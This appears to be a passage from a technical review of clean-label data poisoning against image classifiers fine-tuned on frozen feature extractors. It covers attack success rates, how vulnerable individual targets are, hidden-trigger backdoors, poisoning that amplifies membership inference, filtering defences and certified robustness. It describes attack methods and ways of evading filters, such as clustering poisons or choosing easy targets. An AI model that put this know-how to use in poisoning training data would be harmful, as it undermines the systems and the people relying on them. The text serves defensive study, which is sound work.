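The attack's success depends partly on the choice of classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the three-draw variant of bullseye polytope on all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair. The attack succeeded in 40.83% of trials, compared with 47.25% for the usual task of getting a frog classified as a ship.

The average success rates that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured changed only moderately when the pairs were random, although they describe the change as dramatic. Convex polytope succeeded 83% of the time on the original pair and 88% on random ones, a difference that could be chance. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on the original pair and 92% on random ones. The original pair was harder for both attacks, so the founding papers had not picked an unusually easy task.

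Individual images differ much more in how easily they can be targeted. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 test images of airplanes with gradient matching, a method designed for networks trained from random weights. It alters the poisons so that training on them changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on the mislabelled target would. They tried to make the network misclassify each airplane as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials for every combination of image and class and 1% of the training set poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the combinations succeeded in every trial and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

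To predict which images are vulnerable without attacking them, Xu and colleagues train several networks on clean data and record how often each image gets its correct label. They call this *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA):

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_{m,n} = y_t\}$$

Here $\hat y_{m,n}$ is the label that network $m$ gives the image after epoch $n$, and $y_t$ is the correct label. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when they match and zero otherwise. For CIFAR-10 there were 100 networks and 40 epochs. An image that every network classifies correctly from the first epoch onward has an EPA of 1, and one whose predicted label keeps changing has a lower value.

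The results for frozen fine-tuning are the most relevant. Xu and colleagues followed the set-up of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 1% of the images poisoned. For this setting, they replaced the yes-or-no score in the formula with the network's confidence, and compared the targets that had the highest values with those that had the lowest.

| Attack | High-EPA targets | Low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|
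| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

The classifier labeled every target in this comparison correctly at the end of all the clean training runs, so the low-EPA targets were not just images it already got wrong. The benchmark's average success rates, 22% for feature collision and 85% for bullseye polytope, therefore include a large group of images on which feature collision almost never works and bullseye polytope works only half the time, even though the averages don't show it.

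This fits the ridge model, in which a target is harder to flip if its clean score is far from the boundary and clean images of its own class surround it. The clean head's probabilities support the first condition. Before poisoning, the head gave the poison class an average probability of 14.2% for targets on which feature collision later succeeded and 1.2% for the others. For bullseye polytope, the figures were 4.3% and 0.1%.

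When networks were trained from random weights, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA airplanes and 93.83% on low-EPA ones. Poisoning may not explain all of this gap. In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues discarded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because a clean network already gave the target the attacker's label, but they don't mention doing this for the airplane comparison.

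In a test with ten easy and ten hard targets, poisoning 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set was enough for a 70% success rate on the easy targets. On the hard targets, the success rate was 70% with 1.5% of the set poisoned and only 72.5% with 5%. An attacker who can choose the target may therefore gain more from choosing an easy one than from placing fifty times as many poisoned images.

A network's confidence at the end of training is not a good substitute for EPA, because it can be high even for images the network took a long time to learn. In one test on airplane images, average final confidence was 99.99% for the lower-EPA group and 99.85% for the higher-EPA group, but gradient matching succeeded on 90.5% of the lower group and only 46.8% of the higher one.

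EPA requires the correct label, which a victim doesn't have for new images, so Xu and colleagues also propose the *dominant prediction score*, the share of predictions that go to the most common label, correct or not. Among 200 airplane images, its correlation with success was −0.39 for bullseye polytope and −0.095 for gradient matching, compared with −0.511 and −0.144 for EPA. In a sample of this size, a correlation of −0.095 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though they call the substitute reliable.

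Neither score accounts for the class the attacker wants, so Xu and colleagues also measured the *poisoning distance*, the smallest single gradient step on the weights that would make a clean network classify the target as the poison class. They also calculated a lower bound on the share of poison that could hold the weights at that point. For each true class, they compared the easiest poison class to reach with the hardest. Each measure ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten true classes. The poisoning distance needs only the trained weights, so it can't detect clean training images close to the target.

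EPA did not work on TinyImageNet. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of high-EPA targets and 25% of low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 images. Too few images can't be the whole reason, because EPA worked well for the heads trained on frozen features, which had only 250 images per class. The difficulty probably comes more from learning features from scratch with so little data.

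The paper recommends judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, which is the right test of whether an attacker can get any chosen image misclassified. But if the attacker is free to choose the target, the easy targets are the dangerous ones for the victim. An attacker who only needs some infected leaf to pass as healthy can look for an easy photograph, whereas one who needs a particular photograph misclassified can't choose its position in feature space.

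### Aims that take more poison

Attackers with broader aims usually need more poisoned images than those who want a single image misclassified. A *hidden-trigger backdoor*, for example, is meant to work on a whole class. The attacker pastes a small patch onto images of that class, then alters ordinary images of the poison class until their features match those of the patched images. The patch never appears in the training set.

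When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced this attack with 800 poisons among 50,000 images, it succeeded 69% of the time with an 8-by-8-pixel patch, 33% with a 5-by-5 patch and 20% with a 3-by-3 patch. In the frozen benchmark, which uses 5-by-5 patches and a stricter pixel limit, the rate never exceeded 10%, even with 250 poisons among 2,500 images. One reason for these low rates may be that each patched image keeps most of its own features, so the poisons have to outweigh different clean neighbours for each image the attacker wants misclassified.

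Lowering accuracy on all images takes even more poisons. Lu and colleagues added up to 50,000 poisons to 50,000 clean images in their experiment with a frozen ImageNet extractor. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for their feature-matching attack and for a direct search, which adjusts the pixels in one stage and keeps them in the normal range.

| Poisons added | Feature matching, β = 0.25 | Direct search with pixel limits |
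|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 21.5 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 28.0 | 5.6 |
| 25,000 | 35.1 | 13.5 |
| 50,000 | 42.3 | 17.0 |

Even the figure for 1,500 poisons depends on conspicuous images. When Lu and colleagues removed the 181 poisons with abnormally large pixel values, the accuracy loss shrank from 21.5 points to 7.2. With a vision transformer as the feature extractor and the abnormal images removed, 1,500 poisons lowered accuracy by 6.3 points and 50,000 lowered it by 19.3.

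The condition for training to settle on a bad set of weights shows why this aim is so demanding. If $g_i(w)$ is the gradient of the loss on image $i$ at the weights $w$, training can come to rest there only when

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} g_i(w) + \sum_{\text{poison}} g_j(w) = 0$$

When a model's weights misclassify many clean images, those images produce a large combined gradient that moves the weights towards better values unless the poisons cancel it. A few poisons can do this only if each has very large features. When Lu and colleagues removed the pixel limits from the direct search, 1,500 poisons lowered accuracy by 39 points, but their pixel values were about 290 times larger than normal. With 50,000 poisons, the factor was 14. A targeted attack can leave nearly all clean images correctly classified, so its poisons have a much smaller gradient to cancel.

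A frozen extractor can protect overall accuracy even when the attacker alters every training image. Lu and colleagues tested "unlearnable examples", in which small changes to all the images give a network a false shortcut to the labels. These examples lowered accuracy by 75.5 points when the victim trained from random weights, but by only 7.9 points when the victim trained a head on the frozen ImageNet extractor.

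Poisoning can also aid *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to tell from a classifier's outputs whether it trained on a particular image, such as a patient's scan. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, using feature collisions. They altered images from other classes until their features matched those of images in the class they wanted to expose. The classifier then had to memorise individual members of that class to separate them from the poisons, so it became more confident about images it had trained on than about new ones.

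The attacker knew the frozen extractor, and the victim trained two layers on top of it. With a ResNet50 extractor, adding 1,000 poisons to 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images raised the AUC for membership inference from 0.597 to 0.861. This AUC is the probability that a random member of the exposed class gets a higher membership score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Test accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

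That is a large change on average, but it helped little when an attacker needs few false positives. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of non-members were wrongly flagged, the attack identified 1.73% of members, compared with 1.06% without poison. For tasks with two classes, they allowed 5,000 poisons for 10,000 clean images. On tissue images labelled for the presence of tumours, the poisons raised the attack's AUC from 0.543 to 0.611 and lowered the classifier's accuracy by about three percentage points.

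Smaller budgets worked when the attacker could also choose the labels. With 100 mislabelled images, 1% of the clean total, the AUC for the ResNet50 extractor rose to 0.708. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this test with correctly labelled poisons. Correctly labelled poisons had almost no effect when the victim fine-tuned the extractor, with the AUC rising only from 0.584 to 0.592. Fine-tuning separated the altered images from the ones they were meant to imitate, as in targeted poisoning.

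## Filtering and certifying a small fine-tuning set

A victim who suspects poison can try to remove it before training. Most filters look for images that differ from the rest of their class, which is hard to judge when the class is small. Five poisons among 50 images are a tenth of the class, enough to shift its average. An unusual form of a disease may appear in only three or four clean photographs, and these can look as out of place as a poison. Wrongly discarding 20 photographs from a set of 500 could remove every example of that form, while the same loss would hardly matter in a set of 50,000.

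With a frozen extractor, the victim has one advantage over most attackers because it can see exactly where each training image lies in the feature space the head will use.

### Comparing an image with its neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter based on the fact that a successful poison has the label of one class and the features of another. It has four steps:

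1. Compute the features of every fine-tuning image.
2. For each image, find the $k$ other images whose features are closest to it.
3. Count the labels of those neighbours.
4. Discard the image unless its own label is the most common one among them, or ties for first place.

If a ship image's features lie among those of frogs, most of its neighbours are frogs, so the filter discards it. The victim doesn't need to know which image is the target or which class the attacker prefers.

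The filter can miss poisons if $k$ is too small. If $k$ is 1 and a poison's nearest neighbour is another poison, their labels agree and the filter keeps both. Peri and colleagues argue that $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons, so that poisons can't form a majority of any neighbourhood. Since the victim doesn't know that number, they recommend a $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class. If $k$ exceeds about four times that size, the filter discards so many clean images that accuracy drops sharply.

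### Distance from the class mean

The centroid filter is older and simpler. For each class, the victim averages the features of all the images and discards a fixed fraction of the images, starting with those farthest from the average.

A rough calculation shows when this works. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of a class is poison, that all the poisons lie at one point, and that the clean images lie close together at a distance $D$ from it. The class mean is then

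- $(1-\rho)\,D$ from the poisons
- $\rho\,D$ from the clean images

When poisons make up 10% of a class, they are nine times as far from the mean as the clean images are, and the filter finds them easily. At 50%, the two distances are equal and the filter can't separate the groups. Reaching 50% would take 2,500 poisons in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, but only 25 in a class of 50.

### Results on 500 images

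Peri and colleagues tested both filters on convex polytope attacks, with the usual set-up of 500 fine-tuning images in ten classes and a frozen extractor. They counted only the attacks that had worked on an undefended victim. The neighbour filter, with $k$ set to 50, removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. The centroid filter removed 509 poisons and 9.1% of the clean images.

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the test with bullseye polytope and varied the number of poisons. The table gives averages over 50 targets and eight victims.

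| Poisons | Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | neighbours, k = 10 | 26 | 4.97 | 42.5% | 0% |
| 5 | centroid, 10% of each class | 50 | 4.96 | 42.5% | 0.25% |
| 10 | neighbours, k = 22 | 31 | 9.91 | 57.75% | 0.25% |
| 10 | centroid, 18% of each class | 90 | 8.99 | 57.75% | 3% |
| 10 | centroid, 20% of each class | 100 | 9.93 | 57.75% | 0.25% |

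The neighbour filter discards about 21 clean images whether there are five poisons or ten. The extractor probably places these images near the wrong class, so the filter would discard most of them even without an attack.

The centroid filter's losses come instead from removing the same fraction of images from every class, including the nine that contain no poison. At 10%, it removes five images from the ship class, nearly all of them poisons, and 45 from the other nine classes. A victim who knows which label an attacker would want could filter that class alone. For the growers' cooperative, that label is "healthy", since few people would gain from having a healthy leaf classified as infected.

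When 25 poisons make up half the ship class, the centroid filter fails, as the calculation predicts. Aghakhani and colleagues found that removing 40% of the dataset lowered the attack success rate only from 75% to 70%. The neighbour filter still caught all the poisons once $k$ reached about 50.

If $k$ is too small, the filter misses enough poisons for attacks to succeed. With $k$ set to 1, attacks using ten bullseye poisons still succeeded 49.25% of the time, compared with 14% for ten convex polytope poisons. The filter removed an average of 4.3 bullseye poisons and 7.6 convex polytope poisons, so bullseye poisons more often had another image labelled "ship" as their nearest neighbour.

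Discarding clean images did not seem to hurt accuracy here. Victims that used the neighbour filter reached 93.9% on clean test images, and those that used the centroid filter reached 93.4%. When Peri and colleagues discarded a random 10% of the images instead, accuracy was 91.3%, close to the level Aghakhani and colleagues report for unfiltered victims. The likely reason is that these heads trained aggressively enough to fit every odd image, and the filters removed those images. The extractor had also already learned the ten classes in pretraining. A victim with new classes does not have this advantage, and an odd image may be its only example of an early infection.

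Peri and colleagues also tried a defense that required no filtering, replacing the extractor with one trained to resist adversarial examples. It stopped 98.6% of the attacks but lowered accuracy to about 85%.

### Outnumbered neighbours and targets without a class

The neighbour filter depends on having enough clean images around the target. Suppose that $m$ clean images of the target's true class and $p$ poisons lie close together, far from everything else, and that $k$ is just large enough to cover the group. Each poison then has $p-1$ neighbours with its own label and $m$ with the other, so the filter discards the poisons only if $m$ is at least $p$. A larger $k$ doesn't reliably help, because the additional neighbours come from other classes, possibly including the poison class.

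Aghakhani and colleagues found that when the fine-tuning set had fewer images of the target's class than poisons, most of the poisons passed the filter and the attack still worked. An attacker can't easily supply 51 poisons to outnumber a class of 50 images, but nine might be enough if the cooperative has only eight photographs of a rare disease.

Peri and colleagues studied the same weakness by shrinking the target's class while keeping the other classes at 50 images. The filter began to miss poisons when the class fell below about 70% of the others' size. They fix this by copying images in the smaller classes before filtering, until all classes are the same size. Each clean neighbour then has several votes, and the filter worked almost perfectly at every class size they tried. Copying could backfire if the poison class is the small one, because the victim would copy the poisons too.

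Some targets have few, if any, clean neighbours because they belong to none of the classes. For example, an attacker might want a face recognition system to accept a stranger as an employee. The poisons still surround the target, but the closest clean images may come from several classes, none of which outnumbers the poisons.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by trying to get ten photographs of flowers classified as ships. The attack still succeeded 66% of the time with $k$ at 50, a setting that stopped it completely for CIFAR-10 targets. Stopping it required a $k$ above 150, and the filter then discarded more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean. This case matters because many real classifiers receive pictures of things their builders never planned for.

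### What human inspectors miss

With only a few hundred images, a victim could check each one by eye. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) reports a test of this from *Meta-Sift* (Zeng et al., 2023), in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered features and correct labels, which was close to chance.

That figure is an average over many attacks, and some poisons are easier to see than others. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their attack adds noticeable noise at its usual limit of 25.5 levels per pixel, and much less at a limit near 8. An inspector may therefore catch the most visible poisons, but an image that looks clean may still be poisoned.

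This matters for defences that compare images against a trusted set. According to Han and colleagues, the same 2023 study tested five such defences, and all of them failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One poisoned image among 100 trusted images made one of the defences perform worse than random guessing.

### Learning from a few known poisons

SAGE also uses verified images, but some are known poisons. Han and colleagues reason that an investigation careful enough to certify images as clean will also confirm that some are poisoned, and they consider the poisoned images more informative. Their standard set has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

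Fitting a detector to 22 images would overfit badly, so SAGE fits nothing to them. It uses a separate feature extractor, trained beforehand on CIFAR-100. In each training step, the method predicts the labels of some images from their similarity to others, and adjusts the extractor to improve those predictions. The extractor therefore learns to place similar images close together. To check a suspect image $i$, SAGE compares its features $z_i$ with the features $z_j$ of each verified image:

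$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a clean image, "sim" is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. The result is a weighted average between 0 and 1, and the victim discards the image if the average is at least 0.5.

With two poisons and 20 clean images, the suspect's similarity to the poisons must exceed its similarity to the clean images by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$, assuming it is equally similar to both poisons and equally similar to all the clean images. Han and colleagues give two different values of $\tau$ for what appears to be the same extractor, about 13.0 and 3.5, so the required gap is either 0.18 or 0.65.

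Tests of SAGE covered three attacks, feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, each with three limits on pixel changes and 20 trials per limit. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in all nine cases and discarded less than 2% of the training data. After filtering, no attack succeeded in more than 5% of trials, whereas bullseye polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials without a defence. Between 35% and 51% of the discarded images were clean. With a frozen feature extractor, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2 percentage points.

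These tests used a training set of 50,000 images, even though two of the three attacks targeted frozen extractors. They did not cover small fine-tuning sets, so the results apply to such sets only in part.

The scoring should carry over, because SAGE compares each image only with the 22 verified ones and so doesn't need a large class. Judging from the numbers, it wrongly discarded between 0.5% and 1% of the clean images. At the same rate, a victim with 500 images would lose three to five, far fewer than the 21 lost to the neighbour filter.

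Finding the known poisons is the harder part. A perfect inspector who checks images in random order needs to look at about 200 images, on average, to find two of 500 poisons in a set of 50,000. With five poisons among 500 images, the average is 167, a third of the set. A more realistic inspector, who spots each poison with a probability of 14%, in line with the 2023 study, would find at least two of the five only about 15% of the time, even after checking every image. SAGE is therefore better suited to a victim who has already discovered an attack and traced some of the poisons than to someone who is merely being cautious.

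SAGE also works better when the clean examples cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead, it needed about five known poisons to find most of the others, and it wrongly discarded 1,500 to 2,200 images.

It isn't clear what SAGE detects. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 rarely work on another, so they probably don't collide with the target in SAGE's own extractor either. SAGE may instead detect traces of noise that the attack leaves in all its poisons. Such traces could be fainter in full-size photographs, where an attack can succeed with smaller changes. On TinyImageNet, which has larger images, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, although this still lowered bullseye polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%. Han and colleagues expect SAGE to do less well on images unlike CIFAR-100, such as medical scans.

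Han and colleagues also ran the neighbour filter on the full CIFAR-10 training set. In Peri and colleagues' 2019 tests, the filter had caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons, in groups of 50. In Han and colleagues' 2026 tests, it found on average only between 34 and 219 of the 500 poisons made with feature collision or bullseye polytope, but the attacks still mostly failed. Against bullseye polytope with a limit of 8 levels, removing about 65 of the 500 poisons reduced the success rate from 100% to 20%. Many poisons probably stay close to their own class, where the filter ignores them and they do little harm. The share of poisons a filter finds is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects the victim.

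### Attackers who expect a filter

All these tests used attackers who didn't know about the defence. Aghakhani and colleagues describe two ways around the filters but did not test either. An attacker could add extra poisons close to the first ones, so that the poisons become each other's neighbours, or add enough poisons to move the class mean towards the target. Both methods are easier when the fine-tuning set is small.

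The geometry of the attack limits how well its poisons can evade filtering. Suppose that a flat boundary in feature space separates the clean images of the poison class from the target. If every poison stays on its own class's side, their average does too, so at least one must cross the boundary for the average to match the target exactly. That poison could still pass the neighbour filter if it lands in an empty region where its nearest neighbours are other poisons, and a small dataset leaves many such regions.

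This argument assumes a frozen extractor. MetaPoison's poisons for end-to-end training stayed far from the target in feature space, so a filter that looks for poisons among the target's neighbours would probably miss them. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may be less effective when poisons don't cluster around the target.

SAGE assumes that the known poisons resemble the unknown ones. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would make each one less effective. They left testing this for future work, along with what happens if a poison gets into the verified clean set.

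### Guaranteeing a prediction

A certified defence proves, without trying to find the poisons, that a prediction would stay the same no matter which $T$ training images an attacker replaced, or with what. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) gives such a proof for classifiers with only a few images per class. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the victim and can submit any image under any label, so the guarantee also covers clean-label poisons. The guarantee requires an extractor the attacker hasn't tampered with and the same number of images for every class.

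FCert replaces the linear head with a rule based on distances. Let $K$ be the number of images per class. To classify a new image, the victim measures the distance from its features to those of each training image and sorts the distances for each class, $\delta_1 \le \dots \le \delta_K$. The victim then drops the $h$ smallest and the $h$ largest and averages the rest:

$$R = \frac{1}{K-2h}\sum_{i=h+1}^{K-h}\delta_i$$

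The victim predicts the class with the smallest $R$. One poison placed exactly on the target has a distance of zero, but the victim drops that distance before averaging.

An attacker who controls $T$ images of a class can change only $T$ of its distances. To make the class look as far away as possible, the best strategy is to replace the $T$ smallest distances with very large ones, which shifts the averaged window up by $T$ places. To make it look close, the attacker does the reverse. As long as $T$ is no more than $h$, the extremes are

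$$R_{\max}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2h}\sum_{i=h+1+T}^{K-h+T}\delta_i, \qquad R_{\min}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2h}\sum_{i=h+1-T}^{K-h-T}\delta_i$$

The prediction is safe if $R_{\max}$ for the winning class is below $R_{\min}$ for every other class, no matter how the attacker divides the poisons among the classes.

Suppose the cooperative has five photographs of infected leaves and five of healthy ones, and sets $h$ to 2, so that only the middle distance counts. A new photograph lies at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the infected leaves and 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 from the healthy ones. The middle distances are 3 and 6, so the classifier labels the new photograph "infected".

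| Poisons among the infected leaves | Poisons among the healthy leaves | Largest distance to "infected" | Smallest distance to "healthy" | "Infected" guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | no |

The prediction is therefore safe against any two poisons in total, but not against two in each class. With three poisons in one class, the attacker controls most of its distances, including the middle one, so no guarantee is possible. In general, FCert can tolerate at most $(K-1)/2$ poisons in a class, rounded down.

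Wang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. With one more poison than the certificate allows, some attack will change the prediction or at least produce a tie. That attack may need images that no honest labeller would accept, so clean-label poisons may fail against many predictions that have no certificate.

Wang and colleagues used features from CLIP and DINOv2, a vision model released by Meta. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as a linear head trained on the same few images. In one experiment, they classified photographs of 15 bird species using 15 training images per species, dropped the five largest and five smallest distances, and attacked every class at once. Accuracy was 98.0% without poison, 94.0% with four poisons per class, 53.6% with six and 0% with eight. These figures measure resistance to one attack, not FCert's guarantee, which holds for at most five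 poisons per class.

### How much a guarantee covers

The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the prediction is both correct and guaranteed. Wang and colleagues compared FCert with three older certificates, all based on voting:

- Bagging trains many classifiers on random samples of the data.
- Partitioning splits the data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each, so a poison can change only one vote.
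- The nearest-neighbour certificate counts the labels of the training images closest to the new one.

They report that FCert did best but show the certified accuracies only in graphs. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical results for all of these except bagging and presents a successor called LeFCert. Its training sets had five classes with ten images each. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with $T$ as the total number of poisons among the 50 images. CIFAR-FS is a version of CIFAR-100 for this kind of test, and tieredImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

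| Method | CIFAR-FS, T = 1 | CIFAR-FS, T = 3 | tieredImageNet, T = 1 | tieredImageNet, T = 3 | Birds, T = 1 | Birds, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 76 | 48 | 76 | 56 | 78 | 46 |
| Partitioning | 86 | 60 | 82 | 66 | 92 | 66 |
| FCert | 84 | 72 | 88 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 84 |

With five poisons, all four methods drop to zero. Voting fails because five poisons can turn even a 10 to 0 vote among ten classifiers into a tie. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so a difference of two points is a single image. FCert's lead over partitioning is clear only on CIFAR-FS with three poisons, and even there it is six images.

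LeFCert does better because it also uses the class names. CLIP can convert a phrase such as "a photo of a sparrow" into a feature vector, and LeFCert adds the new image's distance from that vector to its score. An attacker who can alter only the training images can't change that distance. They can change how much weight it gets, but LeFCert also drops extreme values when calculating the weight. The gain comes partly from relying less on data the attacker can alter. A classifier that used only the class names would be immune to this kind of poisoning, but it would work only if CLIP had already learned the classes, which is plausible for sparrows but much less so for faults in one factory's machine parts.

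One of two extensions that Lai and colleagues present assumes that the attacker has to use the same poisons against many test images. This assumption raises certified accuracy on tieredImageNet with four poisons from 71% to 85%, but the gain does not apply to an attacker who targets only one image.

The other extension limits how much the attacker can change each image, and still certifies 48% of predictions on tieredImageNet with seven poisons. However, it allows a total change of only 0.1, measured as a distance across all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 8 levels out of 255 produces a distance of about 12. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the poisons used in ordinary attacks. The extension also takes about an hour for 50 test images, compared with 5.5 seconds for plain LeFCert.

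The basic guarantees are fairly strong for a small fine-tuning set. When one in ten images of a class is poisoned, the same share as five in 50, FCert certifies 84% to 88% of predictions. An attacker who can choose the target will look among the remaining 12% to 16%, though the classifier gets some of those images wrong anyway.

FCert's drawback is that it gives every feature a fixed weight, so it is less flexible than a linear head, which can learn which features matter for the task. This makes little difference with ten images per class but could matter with several hundred, and Wang and colleagues tested no more than 15 per class.

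The victim can compute a certificate without a clean dataset. If at most $T$ images are poisoned, the clean and poisoned sets differ in at most $T$ images. The proof works in both directions, so a prediction certified for $T$ replacements on the poisoned set is the one the clean set would have given. The cooperative could therefore compute a certificate for each new photograph and send the photographs with low values to an expert.
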